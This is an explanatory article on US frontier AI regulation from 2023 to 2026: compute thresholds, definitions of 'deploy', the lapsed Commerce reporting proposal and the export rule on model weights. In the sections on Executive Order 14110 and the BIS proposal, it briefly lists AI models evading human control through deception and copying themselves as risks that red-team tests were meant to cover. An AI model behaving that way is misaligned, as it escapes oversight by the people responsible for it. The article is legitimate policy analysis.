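# US Federal and State Frontier AI Rules of 2025: Covered Models, Deployment and Thresholds

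## How a frontier AI rule decides what it covers

Frontier AI rules are laws, regulations and executive orders about the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Most American AI law regulates how people use AI, for example when a bank scores loan applicants or a campaign fakes a video. Frontier rules instead regulate the handful of companies that build the biggest models, and lawmakers mostly wrote them with very large harms in mind, such as help with a biological weapon. In 2025 the federal government dropped its two frontier rules, one on reporting and one on exports, while California and New York enacted their own laws.

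Few companies fall under these laws. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, put the number under California's law at roughly five to eight. That number depends on a few definitions, and a small change in their wording can add or remove a company.

### The four parts of a rule

Nearly all of these rules have the same four parts. The first is a test for the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. The second is a test for the developer, usually its revenue or its spending on training. The third is an event that triggers the rule, and the fourth is the duty the developer must then carry out.

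Utah's failed HB 286 is a compact example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), its model test would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer test would have limited the heaviest duties to developers earning at least $500 million a year. Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Some duties don't depend on an event. The bill would also have required large developers, those that met both tests, to publish a safety plan. It died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after the White House wrote to oppose it.

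The computing and revenue tests can cover different companies. A start-up with almost no revenue can train an enormous model, and a very rich company can train only small ones. A rule that combines the tests doesn't rely entirely on either. Brookings also noted a concern that companies might stop just short of the computing threshold or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold.

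The event that triggers a rule needs the closest reading, because one model can go through several such events in a year. The developer trains the model, may use it internally, sometimes for months, and may then release it. Sending the model's parameters abroad is an export, and an incident can happen at any stage. Unlike a rule that applies from training, a rule that applies from release does not cover a model kept in-house, however large it is. California's SB 53 uses several events. According to the copy of the text in the document archive AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025), a company can become a "frontier developer" by starting a large enough training run, but it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model.

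### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two quantities mostly determine it. One is the number of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes during training. The usual approximation is:

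operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper on how performance improves with size. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4 more operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because it needs one set of calculations for the parameters and another for the inputs.

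Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

This model was trained with just over 10^26 operations, the threshold that most of the rules use and that first appeared in a 2023 executive order. If the developer had stopped at 33 trillion tokens, about 6 percent less data, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25, and those rules would not have covered the model.

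The formula is easy to misapply to the many large models that now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Both *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) use the number of active parameters in the formula, not the total. A model advertised at a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token would therefore need only 1.05 × 10^25 operations for the same 35 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the first example's figure, although the model's advertised size is twice as large.

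The formula also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Scaling Laws* dropped that part because it was small for the models in the paper, which read about a thousand tokens at a time, but it grows with the length of the text. By the paper's full formula, a model of standard proportions and a width of 16,384 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) would need about 4 percent more computation than the simple formula gives when it trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, and about 67 percent more on passages of 131,072. A developer that trains heavily on long documents could therefore cross a threshold even when the simple formula gives a total below it.

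Operations can also be counted from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved (the utilisation). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, does this following the European Union's method. One small step used eight chips for 900 seconds, at a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and 30 percent utilisation, which comes to 4.86 × 10^18 operations.

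The utilisation figure is the soft spot. For the larger Thomson model, figures measured while training the smaller one gave a total about 2.2 times what a flat 30 percent would have given. Nothing hung on it there, since the total was 4.6 × 10^23 and the EU's own line is 10^25. Near a threshold it would matter a great deal. Suppose 20,000 chips of the same speed run for 67.5 days. At 40 percent utilisation they perform 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and at 30 percent they perform 7.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can't tell which side of the line the model is on. (Nor does the count alone show how capable the model is.)

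### After the first training run

Pre-training, the long first training run, rarely produces the finished product. Developers change the model afterward, and other companies build on it, so a rule has to address these later steps.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set, and it usually takes little compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 models, against around 1 billion for a typical specialised data set. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model above on 1 billion tokens would add 3 × 10^21 operations, or about 0.003 percent of the compute used in the original run. That is far below 10^26 on its own, so it matters only if the rule adds it to the original run.

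In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a question, a program or another model grades them, and training shifts the parameters toward the answers that scored well. This takes more computing per token than ordinary training because the model must also generate the answers. *Understanding Reasoning* counts 2 operations per parameter for each generated token to write the answers, 2 to check them against a reference model, and 6 for ordinary training, or about 10 in total. *When Does Reasoning Help* leaves out the reference model and estimates about 8. Lawyers could dispute whether running a model to produce answers is "training". California's text counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes generating the answers, though the text does not break that computing down into steps.

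Knowledge distillation uses a larger model (the teacher), or its outputs, to train a smaller one (the student) that picks up some of the teacher's abilities. In one version, the teacher scores every training passage and the student learns to match the scores. *When Does Reasoning Help* counts 6 operations per student parameter for each token, plus 2 per teacher parameter. With a student of 20 billion parameters, a teacher of 500 billion and a trillion tokens, the student's own training takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations and the teacher's scoring takes 10^24. The total, which excludes the computation used to train the teacher, is about 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

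The student can also learn from answers that the teacher generated earlier, and this can take little data. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* reports that the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, were trained on about 800,000 samples. A rule that counts only the computation used to train the student will miss nearly every distilled model, so a legislature that wants to cover them needs a separate clause.

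A rule's coverage can also depend on how a model reaches its users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter them, and the developer can't take them back. The parameters of a closed-weight model stay on machines that the developer controls or trusts. Customers often use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive its answers. Most frontier rules treat both routes as release, but an export rule on weights may cover only a transfer of the parameters themselves.

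### Who deploys: the maker or the user

The word "deploy" causes more confusion than any number in these laws, because American statutes use it in two senses.

Under the frontier laws, the developer is the one who deploys a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Opening an API to customers and publishing the weights both meet this definition, but the developer's own use of the model does not. New York's 2025 text was an exception because it also counted the developer's own use.

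General AI laws focus on the businesses that use AI systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), "deploy" means "to use a high-risk artificial intelligence system", and a "deployer" is a person doing business in the state who does so. A system of any size counts as high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a consumer, such as one on a job, a loan or housing.

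A Denver bank that reaches a large model through an API deploys the system, under Colorado's 2024 definition, by using it to rate loan applicants. Under California's definition, the developer deployed the model on the day it opened the API. An AI developer that screened Colorado job applicants with a model it had never released would be a deployer under Colorado's definition, even though it would not have deployed anything under California's.

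That Colorado law never took effect. The state repealed it before its start date of 30 June 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, that materially influences a decision of this kind. It defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT". It drops the definition of "deploy", but its duties still apply to a deployer "using" the technology, so the word seems to keep its older meaning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

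The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines a deployer as "a person who deploys an artificial intelligence system for use in this state" but does not define "deploy". An earlier draft, preserved by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2025), defined it as "to put into effect or commercialize", which would have covered sellers as well as users. Readers usually take the Texas deployer to be the business that uses a system, and the contrast with "developer", a person who builds a system that somebody offers or sells in Texas, supports that reading. But one section forbids government bodies to "use or deploy" a social-scoring system, and the phrase would be redundant if the two words meant the same. The meaning affects penalties, because the state's attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The definition has been in force since 1 January 2026,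 according to the state code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

Neither state's law is a frontier rule, but a reader who applies Colorado's meaning of "deployer" to the California or New York law will look for duties on the customer, when those laws put them on the developer.

### The frontier rules by date

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of 2 December 2026, states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law. Broadband Breakfast's profiles *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) trace the federal efforts to displace state law. Any bill in Congress listed below as "proposed" will expire if it does not pass by early January 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce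 it.

- October 2023 to January 2025: the federal duty to report on models above 10^26 operations. Ended.
- January to May 2025: the federal export rule on model weights. Ended.
- 2025: Michigan's bill, with a spending test and required audits. Proposed.
- 2025: Illinois's bill, also with a spending test and required audits. Proposed.
- June 2025: New York's RAISE Act passes the legislature; lawmakers amend it in 2026. Enacted.
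- 1 July 2025: a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate strips from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Ended.
- September 2025: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate, which would forbid deployment without federal testing. Proposed.
- 29 September 2025: California's SB 53. Enacted.
- 11 December 2025: Executive Order 14365, which sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Enacted, by order and not by statute.
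- 20 March 2026: the White House's framework for a single national standard. Proposed.
- 1 July 2026: the Federal Trade Commission's draft statement that federal rules can displace state AI laws. Proposed.
- 23 July 2026: the FRONTIER Act in the House, H.R. 9925, with the 10^26 test; a sponsor's outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws stand. Proposed.

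## The federal reporting rule that lapsed in January 2025

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order directed federal agencies on matters such as discrimination, privacy and fake images. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building or intending to build the largest models, and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

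Biden addressed that instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, so companies did not have to report anything until the Commerce Department required them to. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers or likely developers. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have added quarterly reports, but the regulation never took effect.

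### The definition and the interim numbers

The order's term for the models it was worried about is "dual-use foundation model". ("Dual-use" is an export lawyer's word for goods with both civilian and military uses.) In the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, a model has to meet five conditions:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word, without labels written by people.
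- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards don't affect whether a model meets the definition, so a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens still meets it if the underlying model could answer them.

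Biden left the measurable part to the Secretary, who was to define "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, three interim tests applied:

| What the test covers | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

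The threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (strings of DNA, RNA or protein) is a thousandth of the general one. By the usual approximation, training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is just over the lower threshold but far below the general one. The order doesn't define "primarily". The lower threshold also doesn't fit the order's definition of the models it covers very well, since a model trained almost entirely on DNA has hardly learned from "broad data" and may not work across a wide range of contexts.

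The cluster test is based on what a machine could do, so a cloud company that owned a big enough cluster would have had to report it even if it trained nothing. A cluster that just met the threshold would need about 12 days at its theoretical top speed to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. A smaller cluster can also reach 10^26 operations if it runs for longer. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined top speed of 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the cluster threshold, but would pass 10^26 operations in 67.5 days at 40 percent utilisation. Their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

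### The reasons for 10^26

Section 4.2 contains no reason for any of these numbers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to giving one in September 2024, when it proposed its regulation in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models by the researchers Rahman, Owen and You. BIS was showing that the rule would spare small businesses, so the remark describes the threshold's effect and does not quite justify it.

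The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, calls the threshold a proxy for a model's capabilities. Together the two remarks suggest that the government may have wanted to hear about models more capable than the ones it already knew about, and used training compute because a company could estimate it before the model existed. That purpose would justify a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 about as well, so it looks as though somebody picked a round number above the existing models.

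As a result, the threshold left out some of the models people had in mind. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023), gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the highly capable models that the order calls dual-use foundation models. If BIS was right that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations almost a year later, GPT-4 was probably below the threshold.

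### The Commerce proposal, step by step

The proposal appeared on 11 September 2024, and BIS took comments until 11 October. It would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, or any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches. The definition included universities and non-profit research centres. The proposal had no revenue or spending test, although the cost of computing had much the same effect. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

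This definition did not cover a foreign company that trained its model on rented American chips, though it might have covered the company's staff in the United States. Another part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that used their machines for large training runs. The interim test for these reports was stricter, because a run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the cluster test.

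A covered person had to notify BIS about two "applicable activities": conducting any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough cluster. BIS changed the cluster test by raising the networking speed to over 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the machines to be in one data centre. It also excluded sparsity, a speed-up from skipping multiplications by zero, from the calculation of top speed. The threshold for biological models stayed at 10^23 operations, but BIS planned to handle them in a separate survey.

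The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the usual formula. If BIS had counted the pair as one, every total would have halved, and a model at 1.05 × 10^26 would have been well under the threshold.

It was less clear which operations to add together. The order's test applied to all the computing used to train a model, while BIS's applied to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning a month later. The model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither step alone would exceed 10^26. The company could have argued that these were two runs and that it did not have to give notice of either.

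Notices were due four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS asked companies to report activities during the quarter and any planned for the next six months. A company that intended to start a large run on 1 September would therefore have had to report it by 15 April, because the April notice covered plans up to 15 October.

That first notice was only an email identifying the activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If the questions arrived on 1 May, the answers were due by 31 May. An incomplete answer had to go back in corrected form within 14 days, and further questions to clarify an answer had a deadline of seven days, which BIS could extend. The questions had to address four topics:

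- training and other development work, under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about them
- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security

BIS wanted red-team testing results on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The proposal required a company to hand over any results it had, but not to run a test, meet a standard or wait for approval.

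A company with nothing new to report still had to email BIS every quarter to confirm this, and could stop only after seven consecutive confirmations, which took almost two years. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law about large AI models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the President demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already held that power by delegation and used it to survey other industries.

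To link the rule to military supply, BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve products that already use AI, such as aircraft, signal-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It added that rival countries were trying to build such models into their own defences. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which companies were building the models, in case it had to encourage more development, and whether the models were reliable enough for military use and safe from tampering. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who used the models, for example to develop weapons.

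The first steps are close to an ordinary industrial survey. The last one is less so, because test results on biological weapons reveal more about a danger to the public than about a supplier's capacity. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it called the information vital for ensuring that the technology meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds like a safety regulator's purpose, but the proposal set no such standards.

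The choice of statute also meant that companies' reports would have gone to officials and not to the public. The act forbids the government to publish confidential business information from these surveys unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

### A duty that began with the training run

Neither applicable activity depended on releasing a model. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept it for its own engineers would have sent the same notice as a company that sold access to the public. It would also have sent a notice about a run it planned in April and cancelled in June. A business that built a product on another company's open-weight model would not have had to send a notice unless its own further training passed 10^26 operations.

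Officials would have known about a model months before anyone could use it, an advantage that rules based on release lack. But the reports were due on fixed dates, regardless of a model's stage of development. In the September example, the company would answer its first questions in May, when there was no model to test. Later notices would bring new questions, but a company could finish its tests in November, release the model in December and not owe another notice until 15 January. The government could then receive the final test results after the model's release.

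### Capability in the definition, a number in the trigger

The proposal repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word, but the notice requirement didn't depend on that definition. A company would have had to send a notice for "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model was dangerous. The definition mattered only after the notice, because most of the follow-up topics concerned dual-use foundation models.

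The order itself can be read more narrowly. The law firm Covington concluded in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that reporting was limited to models that posed a "serious risk" and also met the technical test. BIS's introduction to its proposed rule supports that reading, since it described the rule as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions. The proposed rule's operative text was broader and would have required a notice even for a huge model with no dangerous capabilities. It would not have required one for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if that model could design a pathogen.

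BIS could hardly have used the capability definition to decide when companies had to report planned training, because nobody can test a model six months before its training starts, and a company judging its own model's danger would have had a reason to judge it harmless. An operation count avoids both problems but has to be revised as models change. Covington noted that Commerce could use its discretion over the technical conditions to cover more models, while BIS said later updates might limit how many additional companies had to report. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 returned to a capability definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order calls for classified tests of a system's cyber abilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model".

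### The revocation and what followed

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's archive entry for it, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now marks it as defunct. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and told agencies to then suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. By then BIS had also used the 10^26 figure in its export rule on model weights, and that rule lasted until May.

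The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. BIS could in principle have sent out another survey on its own authority or finished the regulation on a different legal basis.

The proposal formally remained pending after the order ended. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the reporting requirements still under "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 edition of the federal government's twice-yearly list of pending regulations. This is weak evidence that anyone was working on them, because agencies often carry old entries forward. The *Regulatory Reform Report* from OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, does not include the proposal among the actions Commerce completed in fiscal 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies,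 Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's digest of a later agenda, does not include it among the withdrawn rules, though the digest covers only selected trade rules. BIS most likely stopped work on the regulation without finishing it or formally withdrawing it.

Some companies had already reported by then. BIS issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, and wrote in its September notice that it had "collected information" this way. It also mentioned companies that had completed the survey and would have had to report only changes, but didn't name them or say how many there were. The confidentiality rule would normally keep their answers from the public, so it is unknown whether any of them disclosed a training run above 10^26 operations. Almost eight months after the survey went out, the low end of BIS's public estimate was still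 zero.

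## The export rule on model weights, January to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It was the second federal rule to use the 10^26 threshold. BIS issued it under a different law from the reporting rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises export controls for national security reasons. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on 20 January did not affect that power, so the rule lasted almost four months longer than the order.

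Most of the rule's 41 pages limit the sale of AI chips abroad. The rule also added the weights of the largest models to the list of technologies that BIS controls, under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

### Which weights the rule covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more, regardless of the developer's revenue. BIS wrote "more than" 10^26 in other places, but the difference is unlikely to affect any real model.

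The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, and left out only collecting and curating the data. BIS's reporting proposal had left open whether pre-training and later reinforcement learning counted toward one total, and the rule settled that they did. The rule was less clear about knowledge distillation. When a teacher model writes the student's training examples, a developer could have argued that this was collecting data and left the teacher's operations out.

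BIS said it did not set the threshold below 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling those weights would have achieved little. It also wrote that government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with around 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

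### Export instead of deployment

The rule required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the weights, whatever the destination, unless an exception applied. An export sends the weights out of the United States, a reexport sends them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes them to a different user within a foreign country. A developer that kept its model on American machines needed no licence, whether it sold access to the public or used the model only internally.

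BIS concentrated on the weights because they are easy to copy and nearly impossible to get back. Anyone who steals them can run the model indefinitely, and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with a weapon. API access doesn't transfer the weights, and BIS imposed "no new restrictions" on it. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the government would ban API access at approved data centres abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

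The Diffusion Rule covered nearly the opposite activities from California's later law, SB 53. Opening an API and publishing the weights both count as deployment under SB 53, but neither needed a licence under the Diffusion Rule. If a developer had copied an unreleased model to its own data centre in Poland, that would have been an export under the Diffusion Rule but not a deployment as SB 53 defines it.

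Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export". American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so this could have been a serious problem for them. BIS exempted the permanent regular employees of any company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally.

### Who could receive the weights

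The list of allies had 18 members besides the United States: twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Poland was not on the list, although it is a NATO member.

An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies based in these places receive controlled weights without a licence. They could keep the weights at home or in most other countries, as long as the data centre met BIS's security standards. The exception didn't extend to Macau or to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Eligibility therefore depended mostly on the receiving company's nationality and less on the data centre's location.

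| What happens to a closed model above the threshold | Licence |
|---|---|
| An American developer uses it on its own machines at home | Not needed |
| The developer sells API access to customers abroad | Not needed |
| The developer copies the weights to its own secure data centre in Poland | Not needed, under the exception |
| The developer sends the weights to a French company's secure data centre | Not needed, under the exception |
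| The developer sends the weights to a Polish company | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The developer sends the weights to a Polish company's subsidiary in France | Needed, with a presumption of denial |

A presumption of denial means that BIS expects to refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. BIS described this policy inconsistently. One passage of the rule's introduction said BIS planned to presume denial for every application involving these weights, while another said it planned to presume approval for the listed allies. The regulation itself applied a presumption of denial only to companies headquartered outside the listed countries and set no presumption for anyone else. An American company that wanted to store weights at its own site in China would have needed a licence, but the regulation stated no policy for deciding its application.

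The security standards included federal cloud-security certification, a ban on windows in the core server areas, staff vetting, and either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to keep the weights on machines it shared with no other organisation. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If an interface's permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with 500 billion parameters, which takes up a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, that rate was only about 63 kilobytes per second. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these standards.

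BIS also warned cloud providers that controlled weights could leave the country through a foreign company's US subsidiary. For example, an American provider might train a controlled model for the US subsidiary of an Indian company and hand over the weights in the United States, but the subsidiary may well then send them to its parent. BIS told providers to ask such customers about their plans, and said a provider could be treated as having helped to break the rule if the customer then exported the weights without a licence.

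### Models made abroad

The control applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. Under a "foreign direct product rule", American export law can apply to something made abroad with American technology. BIS applied such a rule to any closed-weight model above the threshold that a developer trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules. It believed that training with 10^26 operations required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

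A company in the United Arab Emirates that trained such a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Kenya, and BIS would have presumed denial. The company could have sent them to a French customer under the exception, if the customer met the security standards. The rule would still have covered the model after fine-tuning on other hardware, but it would not have covered a model whose developer used only chips outside American jurisdiction.

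### Published weights and the moving threshold

Two notes to ECCN 4E091 removed some models from the control. Note 1 excluded published weights, however much computing had gone into them. It also excluded a published model that a company had trained further and then kept closed, if the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a number set by Note 2, whichever was higher.

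Note 2 let the threshold rise as open-weight models improved. It excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities). If that number had been 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt, although it was well above the original threshold. The allowance for further training of a published model would have been a quarter of that number, or 7.5 × 10^25. If open-weight models fell behind, the threshold would have fallen again, but never below 10^26.

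BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It also wanted to reduce the rule's economic impact on companies that sold closed models.

The number of operations needed to reach a given ability depends on the training method. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that closed developers had private methods that produced more capable models from the same amount of computing. Suppose ordinary methods took 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model, while one developer's private methods took 1.5 × 10^26. A model that developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be better than any published model, yet it would escape the control if BIS used the figure for ordinary methods. The BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) instead described the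 exclusion by ability, as covering closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". Under that description, the developer's model would have remained under control.

Exporters could classify their own models, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS for a ruling. An exporter making its own estimate would have had an incentive to prefer the higher number.

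Note 2 also applied to published models from any country, so a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold by posting a strong model online. *Open Weights, Open Questions*, a trade-press report published by ComplexDiscovery in the summer of 2026, mentioned a Chinese model that matched top American systems. If the weights of such a model had been public, very few American models would have remained under the control.

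### The arguments over open weights

BIS did not control open weights because it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations and judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build specialised products, such as translation software, that the big developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS cited a July 2024 report from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

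Critics who wanted stricter control saw the exclusion as a major gap in the rule. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the policy to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online. The essay offers no easy fix, because nobody can recall published weights and American courts have protected computer code as speech.

The objection has some force, because a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Polish bank could lawfully have published them for everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS was relying on companies not to publish the weights of their best models, which was reasonable in January 2025 because those weights were among their most valuable secrets. But the rule would not have stopped companies from publishing them if their commercial interests changed.

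China may be moving towards a tiered approach, with free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The Diffusion Rule had no equivalent of the security review, because its controls no longer applied once a model's weights were published.

Companies objected mainly to the rule's restrictions on chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it, mainly over the limits on chip sales. Companies have since defended the freedom to publish model weights. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 companies and organisations behind a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argued that such models widen access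 to AI and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

### A rescission without a clear repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a Federal Register notice and a replacement rule. As a result, no company had to obtain a licence under ECCN 4E091.

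An announcement alone doesn't repeal a regulation, and it is unclear whether BIS ever published the formal notice required to do so. On 21 July 2026, the rule's entry in the Federal Register's database (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) linked it to a planned action called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The action came from the spring 2025 list of pending regulations, and the entry didn't record its completion. AGORA marks the rule as defunct, which is right in practice whatever its formal status.

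BIS appears not to have issued a general replacement for the weights control either. Instead, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to a single company, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The letter named models rather than setting a threshold, and it covered access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule had largely exempted. The department relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

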